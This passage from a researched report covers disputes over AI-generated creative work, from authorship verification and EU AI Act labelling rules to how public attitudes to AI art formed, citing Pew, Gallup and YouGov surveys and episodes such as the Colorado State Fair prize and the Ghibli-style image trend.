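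Jarrel de Matas, an academic who spoke to Global Voices, suggests that authors could defend their work in conversation, as doctoral students defend a thesis. A questioner could ask why a character leaves or what a scene replaced. But some good writers explain their books poorly, and a fluent speaker could study a generated story closely enough to pass.

### Certificates, platform rules and labelling law

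Falsely using the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark breaks an agreement with the Guild, which can make lying riskier. But the mark is least helpful to the writers who most need to prove their honesty, because anyone who doubts their denial of using AI has the same reason to doubt their certificate. If most authors adopted the mark, readers might also begin to suspect those who hadn't.

Amazon can do little to check what self-publishing authors tell it about generated text. Coral Hart, who publishes her AI novels under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text. Her advice makes commercial sense, since people rate the same story lower when they learn that AI wrote it. A disclosure rule without reliable checks therefore penalises honest users of AI most.

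Labelling duties under the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, but they would not have settled any of these disputes. The Act covers generated work in three ways:

- Companies that provide generative models must mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to comply.
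- People who use AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.
- People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that could pass for real, must disclose this. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough.

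A novel is not normally published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so neither Orélien nor Grasset had to label his book under the Act, whether or not he used AI. An illustrator doesn't have to label a generated dragon either, because nobody would take it for a photograph. The machine-readable marks could help identify text pasted straight from a chatbot, but rewording can remove them, and people can run some models on their own computers without any marking. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

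### The cost to writers who used no AI

An innocent writer can lose a lot before anybody examines the evidence. Kundizeza waited a month for the Caine Prize to clear him, and he says some people still believe the Pangram score. New writers are especially vulnerable because they have no earlier books to compare with the disputed one and no loyal readers to defend them. The Commonwealth prize attracts many such writers because it is free to enter and judges the stories anonymously. Granta has stopped publishing its winners, so future entrants have lost that opportunity whether or not anyone used AI in 2026.

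Suspicion also leads people who didn't use AI to give up some of their own expression. According to Global Voices, a secondary school student in Trinidad described a rule that assignments must stay below a certain score on an AI checker. The checker flags her best work, so she adds deliberate mistakes and loses marks for them. A novelist might drop her dashes, or cut a comparison she likes because it sounds like ChatGPT.

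## How did public attitudes to AI-made creative work form?

A writer accused of using AI can lose a prize or a book deal because many readers, editors and judges now think less of generated work. Few people probably had a settled opinion about it before the summer of 2022, when image generators first reached a wide audience. Over the next four years, most of the arguments that critics still use came out of a few public disputes, and pollsters began to measure how many people agreed with them.

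### A prize and a protest

In August 2022, Jason Allen won the digital arts competition at the Colorado State Fair, and its $300 prize, with a picture he made using Midjourney. When he posted the news online, artists accused him of something close to cheating. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, quoted his reply: "I won, and I didn't break any rules."

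Allen probably didn't break the fair's rules. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, the fair defined digital art as work that uses digital technology in its creation or presentation, and Allen said he had told officials about Midjourney. The two judges hadn't known the picture was made with AI, but they said afterwards that they would have given him first prize anyway. So the complaint was about whether people who draw their own pictures should have to compete with someone who generates his with a model, which the rules had never needed to cover. People were also worried about jobs. The cartoonist Matt Bors told The Atlantic that illustrators felt the tool had removed the need to hire them.

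A year later, the fair began requiring entrants to disclose any use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*. Such a rule lets AI pictures compete as long as the judges know AI was used. It addresses honesty, but an entrant who spent a month on a drawing still has to compete with AI pictures.

Artists who protested on ArtStation, a portfolio site for game, film and anime artists, had a complaint that disclosing the use of AI would not resolve. Generated pictures appeared on the site's home page in early December 2022, and within a week users had uploaded thousands of copies of an image with a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reports that they thought the pictures undermined the skill and effort in their own work. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting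 Back Against A.I. Image Generators* describes a larger grievance, that developers were using artists' work to build the generators without asking. One art director said she was considering taking her work off sites like ArtStation so that nobody could feed it into a machine.

Moderators took the protest images down, and users posted more of them. By December 16 ArtStation had added a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to keep their work out of AI systems. But artists had to tag each work separately, and the site left untagged work to copyright law, saying it didn't want to become a "gatekeeper". The Colorado dispute had been about one man's entry, but the ArtStation protesters objected to the generators themselves, so even honestly labelled AI pictures were unwelcome to them.

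### Ghibli pictures, "slop" and "ChatGPT art"

Until 2025, most of the people arguing about AI-made creative work were artists. Then, in late March, a new image generator in ChatGPT let anyone turn a photograph into a scene in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes an entrepreneur in Germany who converted a photo of his cat, loved the result and thought of hanging it on the wall. OpenAI said the tool would refuse requests for the style of a living artist but would allow "broader studio styles". This rule did little to protect Ghibli's founder, Hayao Miyazaki, who was still alive at 84, because the studio's style is largely his.

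Critics responded by quoting Miyazaki's phrase "an insult to life itself". He had said this in 2016, after seeing a computer-generated body drag itself along by its head. The animation reminded him of a friend whose disability makes a high five difficult, and he thought whoever made it had no idea what pain is. He added that he would never wish to use the technology in his work. He was objecting to a careless depiction of suffering, so the remark is weaker evidence of his view of AI-generated cartoons than many of the people who shared it supposed.

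Benton, Choi and Luo (2025), in *An insult to life itself*, used an automated tool to analyse about 129,000 social media posts about the trend from March 21 to April 8. They found 514% more negative posts than positive ones, or about six to one (their text says seven to one). Yet the emotion the tool detected most often was joy. Such tools can misread jokes and sarcasm, and people who made pictures privately may never have posted about "Ghibli AI". The ratio therefore reflects the online argument better than public opinion. Still, a mixture of disapproval and amusement is believable, because people can enjoy the pictures and also think that somebody should have asked the studio first.

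By then critics were calling AI-made work they disliked "slop". Benton and colleagues list "AI slop" among the themes in the Ghibli posts, and in December 2025 the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year. *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'* (Furman, 2025) gives the new definition as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The editors choose the word partly from data on what people look up, and in 2023 they picked "authentic".

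The word "slop" let people complain about generated work without a theory of art or a view on copyright. Merriam-Webster described its tone as "less fearful, more mocking", according to Euronews (2025). The definition covers only bad work, but people who first hear generated work called slop have a reason to expect little of any of it.

In spring 2026 Hilton Als used "ChatGPT art" as an insult for human artists' work in his New Yorker review of the Whitney Biennial, a survey of contemporary art in New York. He meant "facsimiles of facsimiles" by people with little relationship to what they were making. The excerpts in Briefly's *Under the Influence at the Whitney Biennial* show that his targets included a photographer whose dark, textured pictures reminded him of James Welling's work from around 1980, and Aziz Hazara, who reminded him of Wolfgang Tillmans.

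The writer Aruna D'Souza answered that superficial resemblance to earlier art was no reason to dismiss the work, as Hamer (2026) recounts in *A Critique of the Dialogue Surrounding the Whitney Biennial*. Szremski (2026), in *Whitney Biennial 2026*, found the show "totally sincere" and notes that Hazara's prints use data from night-vision goggles that US forces abandoned in Afghanistan. Hazara is unlikely to have copied that from Tillmans. Critics also accuse AI models of empty imitation, and Als's review shows that human artists face the same charge.

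The metaphor was easy to misread. Barton (2026), in the arts-sector column *Is it Art?*, took it to mean that critics had declared a year of "AI-driven" art. The Biennial did include some works about AI. Cooper Jacoby built a rotating device that speaks in an AI voice from the social media posts of dead artists and writers, and Hamer worried about the privacy of the dead. Szremski calls Zach Blas's installation *CULTUS* AI-generated, while the Whitney Museum's *Whitney Biennial 2026* describes it as computer graphics and motion capture on the theme of AI as a religion. Few people outside the art world follow such disputes, so the episode is better evidence of how critics used the word "ChatGPT" by 2026 than of how public opinion formed.

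### What pollsters asked

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, 24% of Gen Z adults in a US survey were interested in reading a book written entirely by AI, according to Statista's *Level of interest in reading a book written entirely by AI*. That was a larger share than in any older generation, although another 24% of Gen Z adults were not interested at all. Statista's *Attitudes towards the impact of AI-written books on the book industry* reports that close to 40% of Gen Z and millennials expected such books to have a mostly or somewhat positive effect on the industry, while most older people had no opinion.

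Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* has the best data on art, from a survey of 5,023 US adults between June 9 and 15, 2025. Pew asked people to imagine finding out that artificial intelligence had made a painting they really liked, and whether they would then like it more, like it less or not change their view. 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view. The sample is large and Pew recruits its panel at random from home addresses, so these figures are a good guide to what Americans say. But the question is hypothetical, and people may react differently to a real painting.

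Attitudes differed widely by age. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. The youngest adults had been the most open to AI-written books in 2023, but two years later they were the most hostile to AI paintings. The questions differ too much to prove a change of mind, since someone can be curious about an AI-written novel and still resent learning that AI made a favourite picture.

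The age gap also appears in advertising. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports a 2026 survey with Bentley University in which 49% of adults had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements, 19% a positive view and 32% neither. Among those under 30, 66% were negative. People aged 45 to 59 were the least negative, at 38%, compared with 46% of those aged 60 and over, so negative views don't fall steadily with age.

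Data on books are poorer, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. In 2025 the polling firm YouGov and Black Château, a book promotion company, asked people how they would feel if they had read a book without knowing that AI wrote it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises* reports that 61% would feel less fulfilled, 5% more fulfilled and 20% no different. In October 2026 Book Insights, which sells research to publishers, released the first wave of a survey of US book buyers. The librarian Becky Spratford (2026), in *Understanding How Our Readers Feel About AI*, relays its main result, that 85% want a book to disclose any use of AI in the writing. Comfort with AI varied sharply by age, but demand for disclosure did not. *Consumer Response to AI Generated Book*, by German market researchers at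 NIM, likewise describes buyers as uncertain and keen to know where a text came from.

YouGov polled 2,014 British adults on February 19 and 20, 2026. About 72% said they would be less likely to read a news article that a language model had partly written, and 3% said more likely. Readers need news, unlike fiction, to be accurate, so this poll can't be used to measure British views on AI novels.

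### Is it unfamiliarity, or worry about AI in general?

Young Americans object more to generated art than older Americans do, even though they use AI more. People often distrust a new technology until they have used it, but if that explained the objections, those who use AI least should object most. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 66% of those under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

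General worry about AI is a better explanation for these attitudes. The table shows Gottfried and colleagues' figures alongside the answers to the painting question, which Pew had asked eight months earlier.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Would like a painting less if AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 66% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 36% |
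| White | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 36% | 40% |
| Black | 49% | 35% | 34% |
| Asian | 70% | 24% | 49% |

White, Hispanic and Black adults use chatbots at almost the same rate, but the shares who object to the AI painting differ by as much as 20 points. In five of the six groups, objections are more common where pessimism about AI's effect on society is higher. Asian Americans are the exception. They are the least pessimistic group, but they object to AI paintings more than Hispanic, Black or older adults do. Six overlapping group averages are weak evidence, and they can't show whether the people who worry about AI are the ones who object to the painting. The gap between young and old adults is 30 points on the painting but 13 points on AI's effect on society, so the young must have some further objection to AI art in particular.

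Attitudes to AI-made creative work only partly followed the rise in general worry about AI. In a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when the figure went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. This was well before the Ghibli pictures or the word "slop" became popular. Those episodes may have changed people's objections to generated art, but they did not make the country as a whole more worried about AI.

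### Do people object because they think creativity is human?

Many people think machines cannot be creative. In 2025, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI, most of them in Europe. About 74% of the public strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The survey recruited through university mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so the sample isn't representative, but the difference is too large to be explained by who happened to reply. In the label experiments by Millet and colleagues, people who thought that only humans can be creative also marked down AI art the most.

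This belief has two weaknesses as a full explanation. First, it is presumably much older than 2022, so it can't easily explain why a generation was curious in 2023 and hostile in 2025, unless the quarrels in between gave people a reason to apply it. Second, if it were the main source of hostility, Americans should object most to AI in the arts, but in Pew's survey they objected more to AI in politics and journalism. About 71% would like a candidate less if they learned that AI had helped write a speech they liked, and 56% would think less of a news article they had found informative if they learned that AI had helped write it. People need to trust politicians and reporters in a way they don't need to trust painters, which suggests that much of the objection is to being misled.

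Practitioners may also be more generous because of their jobs. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners would let companies train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public, and note that practitioners' careers benefit from easy access to data.

### Did the artists persuade everybody else?

In Loakman and Lin's sample, 90% of the public agreed with the ArtStation protesters' main demand, that AI not be trained on people's work without consent. But they might well have said the same if no artist had ever protested, since few people would agree that a company may use somebody's work without asking.

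*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) tests whether the public debate about AI art took up artists' concerns. It sorts public discussion from 2013 to 2025 into topics by similarity of meaning, then matches statements of artists' concerns to the nearest topic. About half of the statements (51%) landed in a topic on authenticity and human creativity. None landed in the topics on copyright, lawsuits or tools for protecting artists' work. Artists may still care about their rights, because the method compares wording and they may describe a lack of consent in different terms than lawyers do. But the result suggests that news coverage of AI art as a legal dispute left out much of what artists were saying.

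Artists also distinguish between kinds of AI. *ORIBA* (2025), a small study of artists who invent original characters, found that their average attitude was 4.07 towards text chatbots and 3.07 towards image generators. Opinions of image generators were more than twice as spread out. One artist objected that generated images draw on many unauthorised pictures, and another would not reconsider until the question of authorship was resolved. Image generators imitate these artists' own trade, so the difference in attitudes may reflect a threat to their work more than a dislike of AI in general.

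The clearest sign that the protests changed standards of behaviour is that thirteen authors came under attack in 2026 for joining a little-known experiment four years earlier, as Miller (2026) reports in *Authors Face Backlash For Participation In 2022 Google AI Study*. Younger people probably see such disputes more often, because artists campaign on the platforms they use most. That could explain why younger people are most hostile to AI-made art, but no study has measured both how much of the campaigning people saw and what they thought before and after seeing it.

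### Does bad work put people off?

People may have learned to expect clumsy work from AI by seeing clumsy examples, but they mainly notice the generated work that gives itself away. Gallup found that 79% of Americans had seen an advertisement in the past 30 days that clearly looked AI-made, a figure that leaves out any that fooled them. Chen and colleagues found that even people who disliked AI art often had a generated favourite that they took for human. In YouGov's British poll, people who believed they had read AI-written articles were about as put off as everybody else (73% against 72%), and a few more of them were drawn to such articles (9% against 3%).

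Online discussion turned more hostile as AI-generated pictures spread. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) used a language model to classify comments in which Reddit users suspected a picture of being AI-made. In early 2023, about 39% of these comments were negative in art forums that banned AI pictures, and about 28% in art forums with no rule on them. By the end of the year, the share had risen in both kinds of forum. The growing number of AI pictures, or a growing sense that posting them was bad manners, is a more likely cause than worsening quality, since the pictures were improving over those months.

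*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed the same Chinese digital painters for several years, which none of the American or British polls did. The painters went from tentative curiosity in 2021 to resistance in 2022, once generated images were all over social media and art forums. Their most common criticism was that the images were shallow. Ten of them insisted that creativity is uniquely human, and one asked, "Can patching things together really count as creativity?" Between 2022 and 2024 their attitudes shifted dramatically again, away from resistance. The study covered only a few professionals and amateurs in one country, and painters who need to earn a living have more reason to come to terms with a tool than casual viewers do. But it shows that the hostility of 2022 was not bound to last, even among people who believed that only humans create.

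### What the young learn from using it

Using AI themselves may even add to people's objections. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked whether using chatbots helps or hurts people's own creativity, and *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026) gives the answers by age. The last column divides the share who said "hurts" by the share who use chatbots.

| Age | Use chatbots | Say it helps their creativity | Say it hurts | Share of users who say it hurts |
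|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 25% | 20% | about 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 27% | 14% | about 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 20% | 7% | about 17% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 10% | 2% | about 9% |

In total, 21% of adults said that chatbots help their creativity and 11% said that they hurt it. Half of adults don't use chatbots, so both views are more common among users. Young users are more than three times as likely as the oldest to report harm. Many of them are students, who are still learning to write and whose teachers warn them about this harm, whereas a retired person who uses a chatbot for fun has little to lose. Someone who has felt her own ideas shrink while a model wrote her essay has a reason other than unfamiliarity to think less of other people's generated work.

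That is a guess about cause, because Pew recorded what people think happened to them and didn't ask the same people about paintings. An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show one group an artist's case against training without consent, show a second group a page of bad generated pictures, and have a third write with a chatbot for a month. They could then ask all three groups and a control group Pew's question about paintings.

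### A tool or the maker

People are much more accepting of AI when a question describes it as something a person uses. In Gallup's survey, 75% found it acceptable for businesses to use AI to help employees brainstorm or draft advertisements if they disclosed it. When AI created the final text, images or videos, 53% found it acceptable. When AI created the people or voices in the advertisement, 62% called it unacceptable even with disclosure.

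Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, asked 150 Americans both kinds of question. When asked to imagine that AI alone had made their favourite work of art, 62% said they would like it less. But when asked whether people who make art with AI are artists, 42% said yes if they give the AI significant guidance, 13% said yes without conditions, and 31% said no. With so few people, each figure could be off by about eight points. The sample came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the results are unpublished apart from the article. However, the pattern agrees with Gallup's much better data.

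Part of the difference is that the two questions are about different works. "Made by artificial intelligence" leads people to imagine a generated work, produced from a one-line prompt with nobody choosing anything, while "uses AI" suggests an assisted work, made by a person with a purpose. Someone can consistently dislike the first kind and accept the second. If a pollster asks only about "AI art", each respondent has to decide which kind to picture.

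The questions also differ in whether they involve deception. Pew asked about a painting that respondents liked before learning that AI had made it, which implies a small betrayal, while Gallup specified that AI use would be clearly disclosed. Questions about AI tools often concern the respondent's own work, or that of a colleague whose effort they can judge, rather than a stranger's.

Attitudes also depend on how much AI contributed. In YouGov's British poll, 91% wanted journalists to disclose AI use in an opinion piece with no human editor, 82% when an editor had been involved, 60% when AI had only supplied ideas, and 49% when it had only checked for errors. But people can object even when AI plays a small role. In Pew's survey, the harshest reaction was to a political speech that AI had only helped to write. Voters accept human speechwriters, so they evidently see help from AI differently.

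The preference for AI as a tool is also weaker in practice than in surveys. Readers in Raj and colleagues' study marked a story down as much for an AI's help as for full AI authorship. Approval among Béchard and Kreiman's respondents depended on how much the person guided the model, but a "written with AI" label doesn't show this. Readers have to guess, and they seem to assume that the person did very little.
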